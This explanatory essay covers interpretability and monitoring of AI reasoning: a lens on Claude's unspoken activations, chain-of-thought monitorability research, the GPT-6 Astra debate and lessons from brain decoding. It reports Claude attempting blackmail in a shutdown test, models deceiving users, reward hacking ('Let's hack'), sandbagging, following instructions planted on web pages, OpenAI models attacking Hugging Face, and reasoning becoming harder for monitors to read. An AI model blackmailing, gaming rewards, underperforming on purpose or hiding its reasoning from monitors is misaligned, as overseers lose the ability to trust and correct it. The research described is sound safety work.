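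This experiment doesn't establish that Claude noticed its own failure and was annoyed. The forbidden topic appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. Claude might produce "damn" whenever somebody forbids a thought, whether or not it manages to obey. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

### The blackmail test

In this test, Claude manages a company's email. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as Claude read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early on.

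The researchers removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, including "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". They ran six versions of the test 30 times each, with and without the removal. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%) with the patterns removed, and in none of the 180 runs without the removal. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3% with the removal.

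Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests another explanation for this result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The removal may only have made it harder for Claude to write words like "test". Claude reads its own reasoning as it writes, so leaving out a remark about testing could change what it does next, even if its unspoken suspicions had no effect.

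Nanda still expects some real effect, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the unmodified runs, including about 52 where it didn't mention a test. If leaving out the remark were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, the chance of no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. This is only a rough check, since other factors may explain why Claude didn't mention a test in those runs.

The result supports only the conclusion that suspecting a test was one of the things that kept Claude from blackmail. In the other 167 modified runs, Claude still didn't attempt blackmail, usually reasoning that it was wrong.

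The experiment doesn't show that the unmodified Claude was plotting, although The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* described it that way. "Blackmail" could have appeared in the lens because Claude was considering it, or because Claude had recognised an obvious opportunity for it. Just before Claude replied, the lens also showed "murder" and "assassination". Words can appear there merely by association, as "murder" may have done. In another experiment, when Claude had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "ocean" and "submarine".

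Another experiment gives clearer evidence that unspoken words can affect how honestly a model behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its principles when interrupted during a task and asked for one. They then tested it, without interruptions, on tasks where an AI agent had made up a software bug and Haiku had to report on the work. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its J-space. When the researchers removed 176 patterns of this kind, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the original Haiku, so the rise wasn't a general effect of removing those patterns from any model.

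In a second test, Haiku played roles with secret instructions to deceive the user. There the removal reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive.

### What a successful swap leaves open

Changing an activation gives better evidence than reading it that an unspoken word affects a model's decision. If the word merely accompanies the decision, replacing it shouldn't change the answer. But a changed answer doesn't show what the model did with the new word.

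*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) illustrates this with a network whose parts send each other messages. One part stores the fact that Jeff has the football, and another stores the fact that Jeff is in the room. To answer where the football is, the first part could send "Jeff", and the second could look up his location. But if the first part had access to both facts, it could send "room", and the second would only have to repeat it. Cutting the connection would prevent a correct answer in either case.

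He and Wu test whether a network merely repeats a message or combines it with its own knowledge. They insert a message from another story, where Bill has the football in the kitchen, into a story where Bill is in the hospital. The network will answer "kitchen" if it repeats the message and "hospital" if it combines the message with what it knows. In a small language model they built for the purpose, 97% of the answers followed the "hospital" pattern. They warn that large models are harder to test because information can travel by other routes.

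The France experiment partly answers this question for Claude. The same "China" pattern led to "Beijing" for one question and "Asia" for another, so later layers must have selected the fact relevant to each question. But the overall success rate was low, so other explanations are possible in other cases.

Nanda's team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping words that the model was about to report had a weak effect, and getting it to hold a topic in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an unstated middle step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step. The "France" pattern may therefore have worked in Qwen partly because it resembles the "Paris" pattern. In Claude, the timing test counted against that explanation.

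A model can also have information in words without acting on it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models wrong answers from tools and other sources. In some logic problems, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. In the open model Llama, the J-space contained none of the information that determined whether the model would adopt the answer, and they found the same separation in Qwen. Seeing through the lens that a model has noticed an error is therefore weak evidence that the model will avoid the error.

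### What Dehaene and Naccache accept and question

According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace shared by the brain's specialised systems. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory, so they have an interest in its success. Dehaene also discloses that he used Claude to help with the first draft of their commentary.

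Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space makes information available for flexible use, which they consider one of two requirements for consciousness in a machine. The other is self-monitoring, and they see only preliminary signs of it. They write that the lens gives considerable insight into what Claude "thinks" (their quotation marks).

They were less sure that information enters the J-space in the all-or-nothing way that it enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving Claude blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, they settled close to one country or the other. This supports the case for reading thoughts, because it suggests that the lens can show which interpretation Claude is using.

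Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts at once was a lot, since people can usually hold three or four in working memory. Later experiments suggested that many of the 25 words describe the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present across all layers at a time, and one or two in any single layer. A long list of words from the lens may therefore represent very few thoughts.

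Another test they suggested shows that representing a word internally can help Claude avoid saying it. Claude read about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and was told to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to. But when Claude was told to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal.

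The differences Dehaene and Naccache stress most are that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no brain-like activity that continues without input. These matter a great deal for whether Claude has a self, but less for whether researchers can read its thoughts in the functional sense, which doesn't require Claude to feel anything.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, agree that Claude has some information it can report and reason with. But they don't think the experiments have shown that this information forms a single stream. Claude might use separate mechanisms for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example. A list from the lens might then mix words from several unrelated processes, and reading them as one train of thought would be a mistake.

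### What the lens misses

The lens can show only concepts that have their own token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model with instructions hidden in its input, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Some concepts may not appear at all. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda's team found phrases meaning "what does it mean" when Qwen read puns and other ambiguous text. A model with an English vocabulary might do the same, but the lens couldn't show it. Work such as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) aims to extend the lens to longer expressions.

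The lists also leave out how the words relate. A list containing "Claude", "executive" and "threat" wouldn't show who was threatening whom. The Texas brain decoder had a similar weakness, though it produced sentences rather than lists.

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens is missing something in those layers or whether they contain nothing that Claude could put into words. Even in the middle layers, they sometimes can't make sense of the top words. Some of the noise may come from the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the effects the lens measures come mostly from a small share of token pairs, and proposes leaving out the rest.

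Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, told MIT Technology Review that the lens was "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp", The Next Web reported. Nanda would use it at the start of an investigation to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, and researchers could then test those explanations in other ways. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

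The hardest gap to close is behaviour that training has made so automatic that it no longer needs the J-space. Claude can break lines of text at the right width without a character count appearing in the lens, although the count does appear if somebody asks for it. This pattern may not be universal. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the test on models that run text through the same layers several times, and only one, Ouro, showed it. Still, if training rewarded a model for cheating often enough, cheating might become as automatic as line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model.

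## Does a model's written reasoning show what it is thinking?

A model's chain of thought shows part of what the model is computing. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out steps, some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. On easier problems, the text can leave out things that changed the answer, and recent models need written steps for fewer problems.

### Thinking aloud

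A chain of thought needs no decoder, so there is no translation to get wrong. Reading one is more like listening to someone think aloud than like scanning a brain, but people who think aloud may skip steps, make their reasoning sound neater than it was, or not know where an idea came from.

How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted depends partly on its training, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. If you ask an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, it writes in the way its training rewarded, which means looking helpful and harmless. Reasoning models learn to write at length before answering, but their training mostly rewards them for the final answer, whatever the reasoning looks like. The reasoning can therefore include things that training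 would have discouraged in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. If layer 80 computes a result, layer 20 can't use it, even at the next token, unless the model writes the result as text, which then enters at the first layer like any other input.

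This limits how many steps a model can take one after another without writing. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of steps is

longest chain = L × (T + 1)

A model with 100 layers that writes no reasoning can take at most 100 steps one after another, however long the prompt is. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the limit rises to about 100,000. Each layer does a lot of work at once, so these steps aren't comparable to human reasoning steps, but a long enough calculation has to go through the text.

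Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They also describe a propensity to think out loud, meaning that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Both help a monitor, but necessity is more reliable because the next round of training can change the propensity.

Even when a model has to write down some of the reasoning it uses, a reader might not understand it, and the most important part might be missing. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable by default because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the usual way. They are less sure that the worst actions require much reasoning. Planning to steal the model's own weights (the numbers that define it) without anybody noticing probably does, but deleting a company's records might take one command if the company has given the model access.

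### What monitors have caught

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have someone investigate.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested ways to detect reward hacking by models such as OpenAI's o3-mini on programming tasks. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought could be far more effective at detecting this than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

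A model's written reasoning can be surprisingly explicit. Korbak and colleagues quote reasoning that included "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second example is particularly useful because a record of the payment alone would not show that the model had followed instructions planted on a web page. Reading the reasoning has also helped researchers find faulty tests, such as those a model failed because of a bug in the software around it.

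In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, says that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

These examples show that monitoring can work, but not how often it does. A monitor can miss a problem when the reasoning looks innocent, and such cases are much less likely to end up in a list of successes. To estimate how often a monitor misses something, researchers need tests where they already know the right answer.

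### How OpenAI tests monitorability

OpenAI has released some of the tests it uses. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect of the change.
- Process tests ask about the way the model reached its answer, for example on a competition mathematics problem.
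- Outcome-property tests ask about some feature of what the model did, on tasks such as coding problems that are impossible to solve.

The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two success rates, which is the same as multiplying them:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases correctly left alone)

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. This score is fairer than simple accuracy when misbehaviour is rare, because a monitor that never flagged anything would then be accurate almost all the time.

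Intervention tests need to correct for the times a model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks answer C 10% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one. The hint adds 60 percentage points, so it accounts for about six in seven of the C answers given with the hint (0.6/0.7). The test shouldn't penalize a monitor for failing to find the hint's influence in the remaining one in seven.

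OpenAI estimates this effect from 30 answers with the change and 30 without, so few that chance can matter. It used to keep every problem on which the change seemed to have any effect in the expected direction. But a hint that does nothing will still seem to work about half the time. In a set of 1,000 problems where only 100 hints worked, about 450 of the other 900 would be kept too. The monitor would then lose marks for missing an influence that didn't exist.

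Guan and colleagues now use 18 of each set of 30 answers to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. This stops the same lucky run of answers from both qualifying a problem and inflating its score. About 2% or 3% of useless hints would still pass the first stage.

The correction removed one worrying result, an apparent drop in monitorability as OpenAI trained a leading model. The drop appeared on a test of sandbagging, which means getting answers wrong on purpose. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging on the test, so the score largely reflected noise. When a model is reported to have become harder to monitor, it is therefore worth checking whether it still misbehaves often enough for the test to work.

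*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a cheaper approach.

"A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability" (2025) describes a test in which a capable language model, given a standard prompt, rates a chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The test is quick to run on any model, but a convincing justification that the model made up afterwards could also score well. Checking whether a model relies on its written reasoning takes an experiment. For example, Korbak and colleagues recommend altering the reasoning partway through to see whether the answer changes.

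### Hints that models used and did not mention

The best-known evidence against trusting a chain of thought comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C. If a model switched to the hinted answer when it saw the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

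The researchers planted the hints, so they knew what had influenced the answer, which is rare in work on the inner states of models. The result shows that a chain of thought can't be treated as a full list of a model's reasons. If a model doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor had no influence.

We learn less from hint tests about whether monitors can catch a complicated plan. A model can adopt the hinted answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness tests in general, which mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write. A model that had to break into a computer over several hours would have more need to write down its steps, though it could still leave out why it was taking them.

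### Should anyone call these tokens thoughts?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objects to calling the text "thoughts" or "reasoning". He prefers "intermediate tokens", because text that looks like a person's reasoning may not play the same role in producing the answer.

He and his colleagues have experimental support for this. They trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. They then trained other models on steps from mazes other than the one being solved. These models did about as well, and sometimes better, so the extra tokens evidently helped for some reason other than their apparent meaning.

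This is a good reason not to assume that readable text explains an answer, but how far the result applies to large commercial models is less clear. The maze models learned only from mazes and search steps. Large models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which "carry the 2" is usually followed by a calculation that uses the 2.

People who accept the objection can still want to keep monitoring. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) cites Kambhampati on the method's imperfections but also argues that making models harder to monitor is a mistake. The two positions are compatible because a monitor only has to predict what the model is doing.

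### How an incomplete account can be useful

Guan and colleagues use long multiplication to illustrate the difference between faithfulness and monitorability. A model might leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it doesn't need to work it out. Its chain of thought is not completely faithful, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring, and also considers complete faithfulness hard or impossible to measure.

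A monitor can still be useful if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a company runs an AI agent 100,000 times and the agent misbehaves in 100 of those runs. A monitor catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 runs, which is 999 runs. Only about 7% of its warnings are correct, but the company can find most of the misbehaviour by checking 1,079 runs instead of 100,000.

The same monitor would be a poor basis for declaring the agent safe, since it missed 20 runs. "Let's hack" in a chain of thought is a good reason to investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence that the agent is safe. Korbak and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring as an additional layer of protection, and warn that innocent-looking text is not strong evidence of safety where a model can do the relevant reasoning in its activations.

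### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, which means passing information through the same block of layers more than once before producing a token. According to Kahn, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Chivers (2026) explained the concern to general readers, but the headline, *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, went well beyond the evidence.

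Recurrent depth lets the model take more steps before it has to write anything. The number of extra steps depends on how many times the block repeats. Recurrent depth doesn't hide text that the model would otherwise show. The table uses an imaginary model with 100 layers.

| Design | Notes written | Longest chain of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 100 |
| 50 of the layers run twice | None | 150 |
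| 50 of the layers run 100 times | None | 5,050 |
| Ordinary | 1,000 tokens | 100,100 |

华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the computational depth of current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is much closer to the second row than the third, and it still has to work through long calculations in its text. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

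Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and repeating the block many more times, until models rarely had to write anything down. Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had warned about designs of this kind in a 2025 paper. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the paper also asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice for AI now has them report it to the EU's AI Office.

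Astra did prove harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, says that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than theirs did. OpenAI had corrected its scoring method five months earlier, so the error in the sandbagging test is unlikely to explain the difference.

The architecture may not explain it either. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines whether looping hides a model's reasoning. The Chinese translation summarises Raschka's answer as no, on the grounds that a stronger model needs to write out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. It gives the example of two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable.

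That is a fair defence of short reasoning, since a monitor loses little if a model has left out only its dead ends. But it implies that models of any architecture will need to write less as they improve, which isn't very reassuring about monitoring in general. OpenAI's tests also found a loss of incriminating information in particular, which shorter text alone doesn't show.

### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

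Pachocki said much the same in his reply to the report. In a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, he called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and his reasons did not depend on changes in architecture.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. The first is how well the model can solve problems without a chain of thought, because a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning may not do so. The second is how far the model can control what its chain of thought looks like. The more control it has, the less safely a reader can assume that the text is a by-product of solving the problem.

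Models got better at working without notes when their base model had a lower perplexity. A base model is what developers have after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it always gave the right token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The link probably exists because predicting some tokens well, such as those in the last line of a calculation, requires working out the result in one go.

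Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without notes, so architecture can make the trend worse. This is consistent with Pachocki's September post, since the trend could exist without those changes. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

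Much of this is a side effect of how developers improve models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and asks every leading lab to publish the relationship for its own models. This correlation can't show that lower perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. The cause hardly matters for monitoring, as long as models keep gaining this ability as their perplexity falls.

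OpenAI has little to gain from reporting that one of its main safety methods is weakening, which makes the finding more credible. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, warned about the same problem in May. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also supports the finding. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May.

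The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

Suppose a model is equally likely to carry out a request or refuse it, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading its reasoning lets you predict which it will do with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

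The reward has a gap, because reasoning that contained the answer but no reasons would still be very informative about the output. A monitor could use it to stop a harmful action, but an investigator would learn little about why the model chose that action.

Anthropic is preparing to depend less on written reasoning. Its interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was prioritising research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. The reasons included Claude Mythos 5.2's progress at working without notes and OpenAI's finding that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

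Because Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without notes, a monitor has to rely less on the model's need to write things down and more on its habit of doing so. This doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything. But if the habit weakens too, investigators of the next incident may have to work mainly from activations, with tools that are better at suggesting a topic than at establishing what a model intended.

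## Which lessons of brain decoding carry over to AI models?

Two warnings from brain decoding apply to AI models almost unchanged. A fluent generator can make weak evidence look detailed, and a program can extract information that the brain or the model never uses. The methods for checking a readout differ much more. AI researchers can repeat and alter a model's computation in ways neuroscientists can't with a brain, but they usually have no record of the right answer to check the readout against.

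The table applies the five questions for any claim of mind-reading to both cases.

| Question | Brain scans | A model's activations | A model's chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the subject have to do? | Lie still, pay attention and sometimes imagine things on cue | Process text as usual, but researchers need access to the model's internals | Write out its reasoning |
| What data trained the reader? | Scans paired with known pictures or stories, some of them from the same person | For NLAs, activations and another model's guesses; for the J-lens, measurements of how activations affect later output | None, because the text is usually in English |
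| What did the generator supply? | Much of the detail in pictures and the wording of sentences | For NLAs, the wording and many false details; the J-lens has no generator | Nothing, though the model may leave out what mattered |
| How fine is the output? | The subject and rough layout of a picture, or the gist of a story | A few short passages, or a list of single words | Whole sentences |
| What did researchers check it against? | The picture or story, or the instruction to imagine one | The text, planted secrets, and what the model does after they change an activation | Planted hints, and what the model does after they edit the reasoning |

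### Fluent output from weak evidence

Ienca compares brain decoding to translation, or to reading unfamiliar handwriting, because the decoder has to infer the most probable content. A pharmacist reading a scrawled prescription, for example, tends to read it as the name of a common drug and is usually right.

An NLA also fills gaps with likely content, but its mistakes may be biased differently. An image generator might turn an odd beach into a typical one. An NLA learned its style from guesses about a language model's thoughts, so its mistakes could lean towards what people expect an AI to think. These mistakes matter more because a false sentence about deception could start an investigation, or a false but innocent one could lead people to end it.

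Extra detail makes a description more convincing, though it should make it less so. In Anthropic's test, 64% of an NLA's claims about themes were true, but only 24% of its claims about details were. At those rates, a description with one theme and one detail would have at most a 24% chance of being right about both.

The control that exposed weak brain decoders would also work for NLAs. Researchers could show people a text with two descriptions, one generated from an activation in that text and one from an activation in a different text on the same topic. If people couldn't pick the right description, the details would be uninformative. If the texts were on different topics, an NLA could pass by getting only the topic right.

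### Does the brain use what a decoder finds?

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Here, "represents" means that the pattern carries the information and plays a part in the brain's processing because it does so.

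There is a reasonable argument for the dictum. Many decoders simply take a weighted sum of voxel activity, and a neuron that receives signals from many others does something roughly similar. If such a simple program can get information out of a brain area, the next brain area presumably can too.

But even a simple program will use any difference that improves its accuracy, including differences the brain doesn't use. The visual area V5/MT+ specialises in motion. Most of its cells respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study, a motion decoder was 86% accurate with data from the primary visual cortex and 65% accurate with data from V5/MT+. The early visual areas seem to have a slight bias in how they respond to different directions, which fMRI can detect and which V5/MT+ lacks. Ranking brain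 areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly identify the primary visual cortex as the specialist in motion.

*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the distinction with a thermostat. The current in the wire carries information to the heater only if the heater responds to it. If the heater responds to the timing of pulses and ignores their strength, an engineer might still be able to work out the temperature from the strength, but that would reveal nothing about how the thermostat works. De-Wit and colleagues argue that neuroscientists too often ask what an experimenter can learn from a signal, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can do with it.

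A decoder can succeed even if it is based on a wrong assumption about how the brain encodes something. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, which looks nothing like "13", but a program can learn to convert one to the other because the relationship is systematic. Similarly, an NLA's success in producing English is weak evidence that a model's own processing resembles English sentences.

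Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, points out that the programs used for decoding aren't designed to track causes, and can infer causes from effects just as well as effects from causes. For example, you can infer from wet pavement that it rained, but drying the pavement won't change the weather.

Failing to decode information is also weak evidence that it is absent. Ritchie and colleagues cite recordings from macaques in which individual neurons clearly distinguished one face from another, although fMRI decoding of the same areas could not. Similarly, a model may suspect a test even when an NLA or the J-lens shows no sign of it.

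### What decoding is still good for

In *Mental state decoders* (2024), Vigotsky, Iannetti and Apkarian argue that fMRI decoders can't separate the brain's mechanisms from their by-products, and so don't help explain how the brain works. They also think logical and ethical constraints probably rule out using these decoders for real-world decisions, and that the time and money spent on them should go to other research.

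Decoding alone can't identify a mechanism, but it can show researchers where to look. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Haxby and colleagues could tell from brain activity when someone was viewing a face, even after leaving out the area that other researchers considered the brain's face module. Older methods, which averaged the activity across a whole area, had missed this extra information. The result doesn't prove that the brain uses the information, but it gave researchers a reason to find out.

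Decoders can also be useful without explaining anything, even when nobody knows why they work. Engineers who use brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb pay little attention to whether their programs resemble anything in the brain, because the patient only needs the cursor or limb to go to the right place. Many of these devices use implanted electrodes, so they don't refute a claim about fMRI.

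Linking a decoder's results to behaviour strengthens the evidence. In another experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people in a scanner had to tell shapes apart. A decoder could detect a shape's category in early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. In a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, it could do so only when the person was right, which suggests that people's answers depended on that area.

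Even that isn't conclusive, since an area can contain information that tends to accompany a correct answer but doesn't help produce it. Ritchie and colleagues put more weight on studies that use the detailed arrangement of brain activity to predict behaviour. In some of these, people categorised a picture faster when the activity pattern it evoked was further from the decoder's dividing line between two categories. You would expect this if the brain used a similar dividing line, because pictures far from the line would be easier to classify.

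### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about false results from fMRI comes from a scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) report that they showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The fMRI signal during the photographs differed significantly from the signal during rest in 16 of the 8,064 voxels they searched, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

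Bennett and colleagues first counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 tests. With 8,064 voxels, chance alone would produce about eight such differences on average, and these can form clusters because noise often affects neighbouring voxels together. Doing more tests therefore requires a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here would give about one in 161,000 for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and none of the salmon's voxels passed either.

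Many researchers were skipping this step. In the journal version of their paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 (74%) had used a correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used one.

Live Science reported that some bloggers thought the fish was still thinking, or that the result was evidence of a soul. Bennett told the site that the aim was to get the minority of researchers who reported uncorrected statistics to start correcting them.

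The salmon study is a poor argument against the brain decoders covered so far, because their main results are scores on pictures or stories that the researchers kept out of the training data. Those scores leave far fewer opportunities for a chance result than thousands of separate tests do. The study's more general lesson is to run the whole analysis on something that can't possibly have the property you are looking for.

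### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this lesson to neural networks. It describes the salmon's voxels as predicting social emotions, which slightly overstates the original finding, because Bennett's team only compared the scans taken while the salmon was shown photographs with those taken at rest. For a similar control, AI researchers can test their methods on a network with random weights. The network has the same structure as a trained one but has learned nothing, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in it is wrong.

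The paper tests this on probes, simple programs that learn to predict some property from a model's activations. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but so did probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The results for the trained model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies at any layer.

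Even a random network will usually produce different activations for "awful" and "wonderful", and the probe can learn from its own training examples which one goes with a bad review. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that BERT itself had learned anything about film reviews.

The paper turns the comparison into a formal test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

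If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 1%. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 8%, which is too high for the usual 5% threshold.

Some results hold up under the test, but less strongly. In another experiment, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation from the numbers the model assigns to each token before its first layer. When the researchers kept those numbers but randomised the layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so they seem to add some geographical information, but much of the "map" that a probe finds in a late layer was already available before the first layer.

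*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar. A trained network can contain information it never uses, and researchers have to change the network to find out whether it uses the information. Even that can mislead them if the network has more than one way of reaching the same answer. Suppose that parts A and B both copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still copies the input. The same is true of setting only B to 0, so a researcher who tests one part at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

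Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 is more revealing, because the output changes from 0 to 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. This is a reason to give more weight to experiments that swap one concept for another, such as "spider" for "ant", than to failed attempts to change a model's behaviour by removing a concept.

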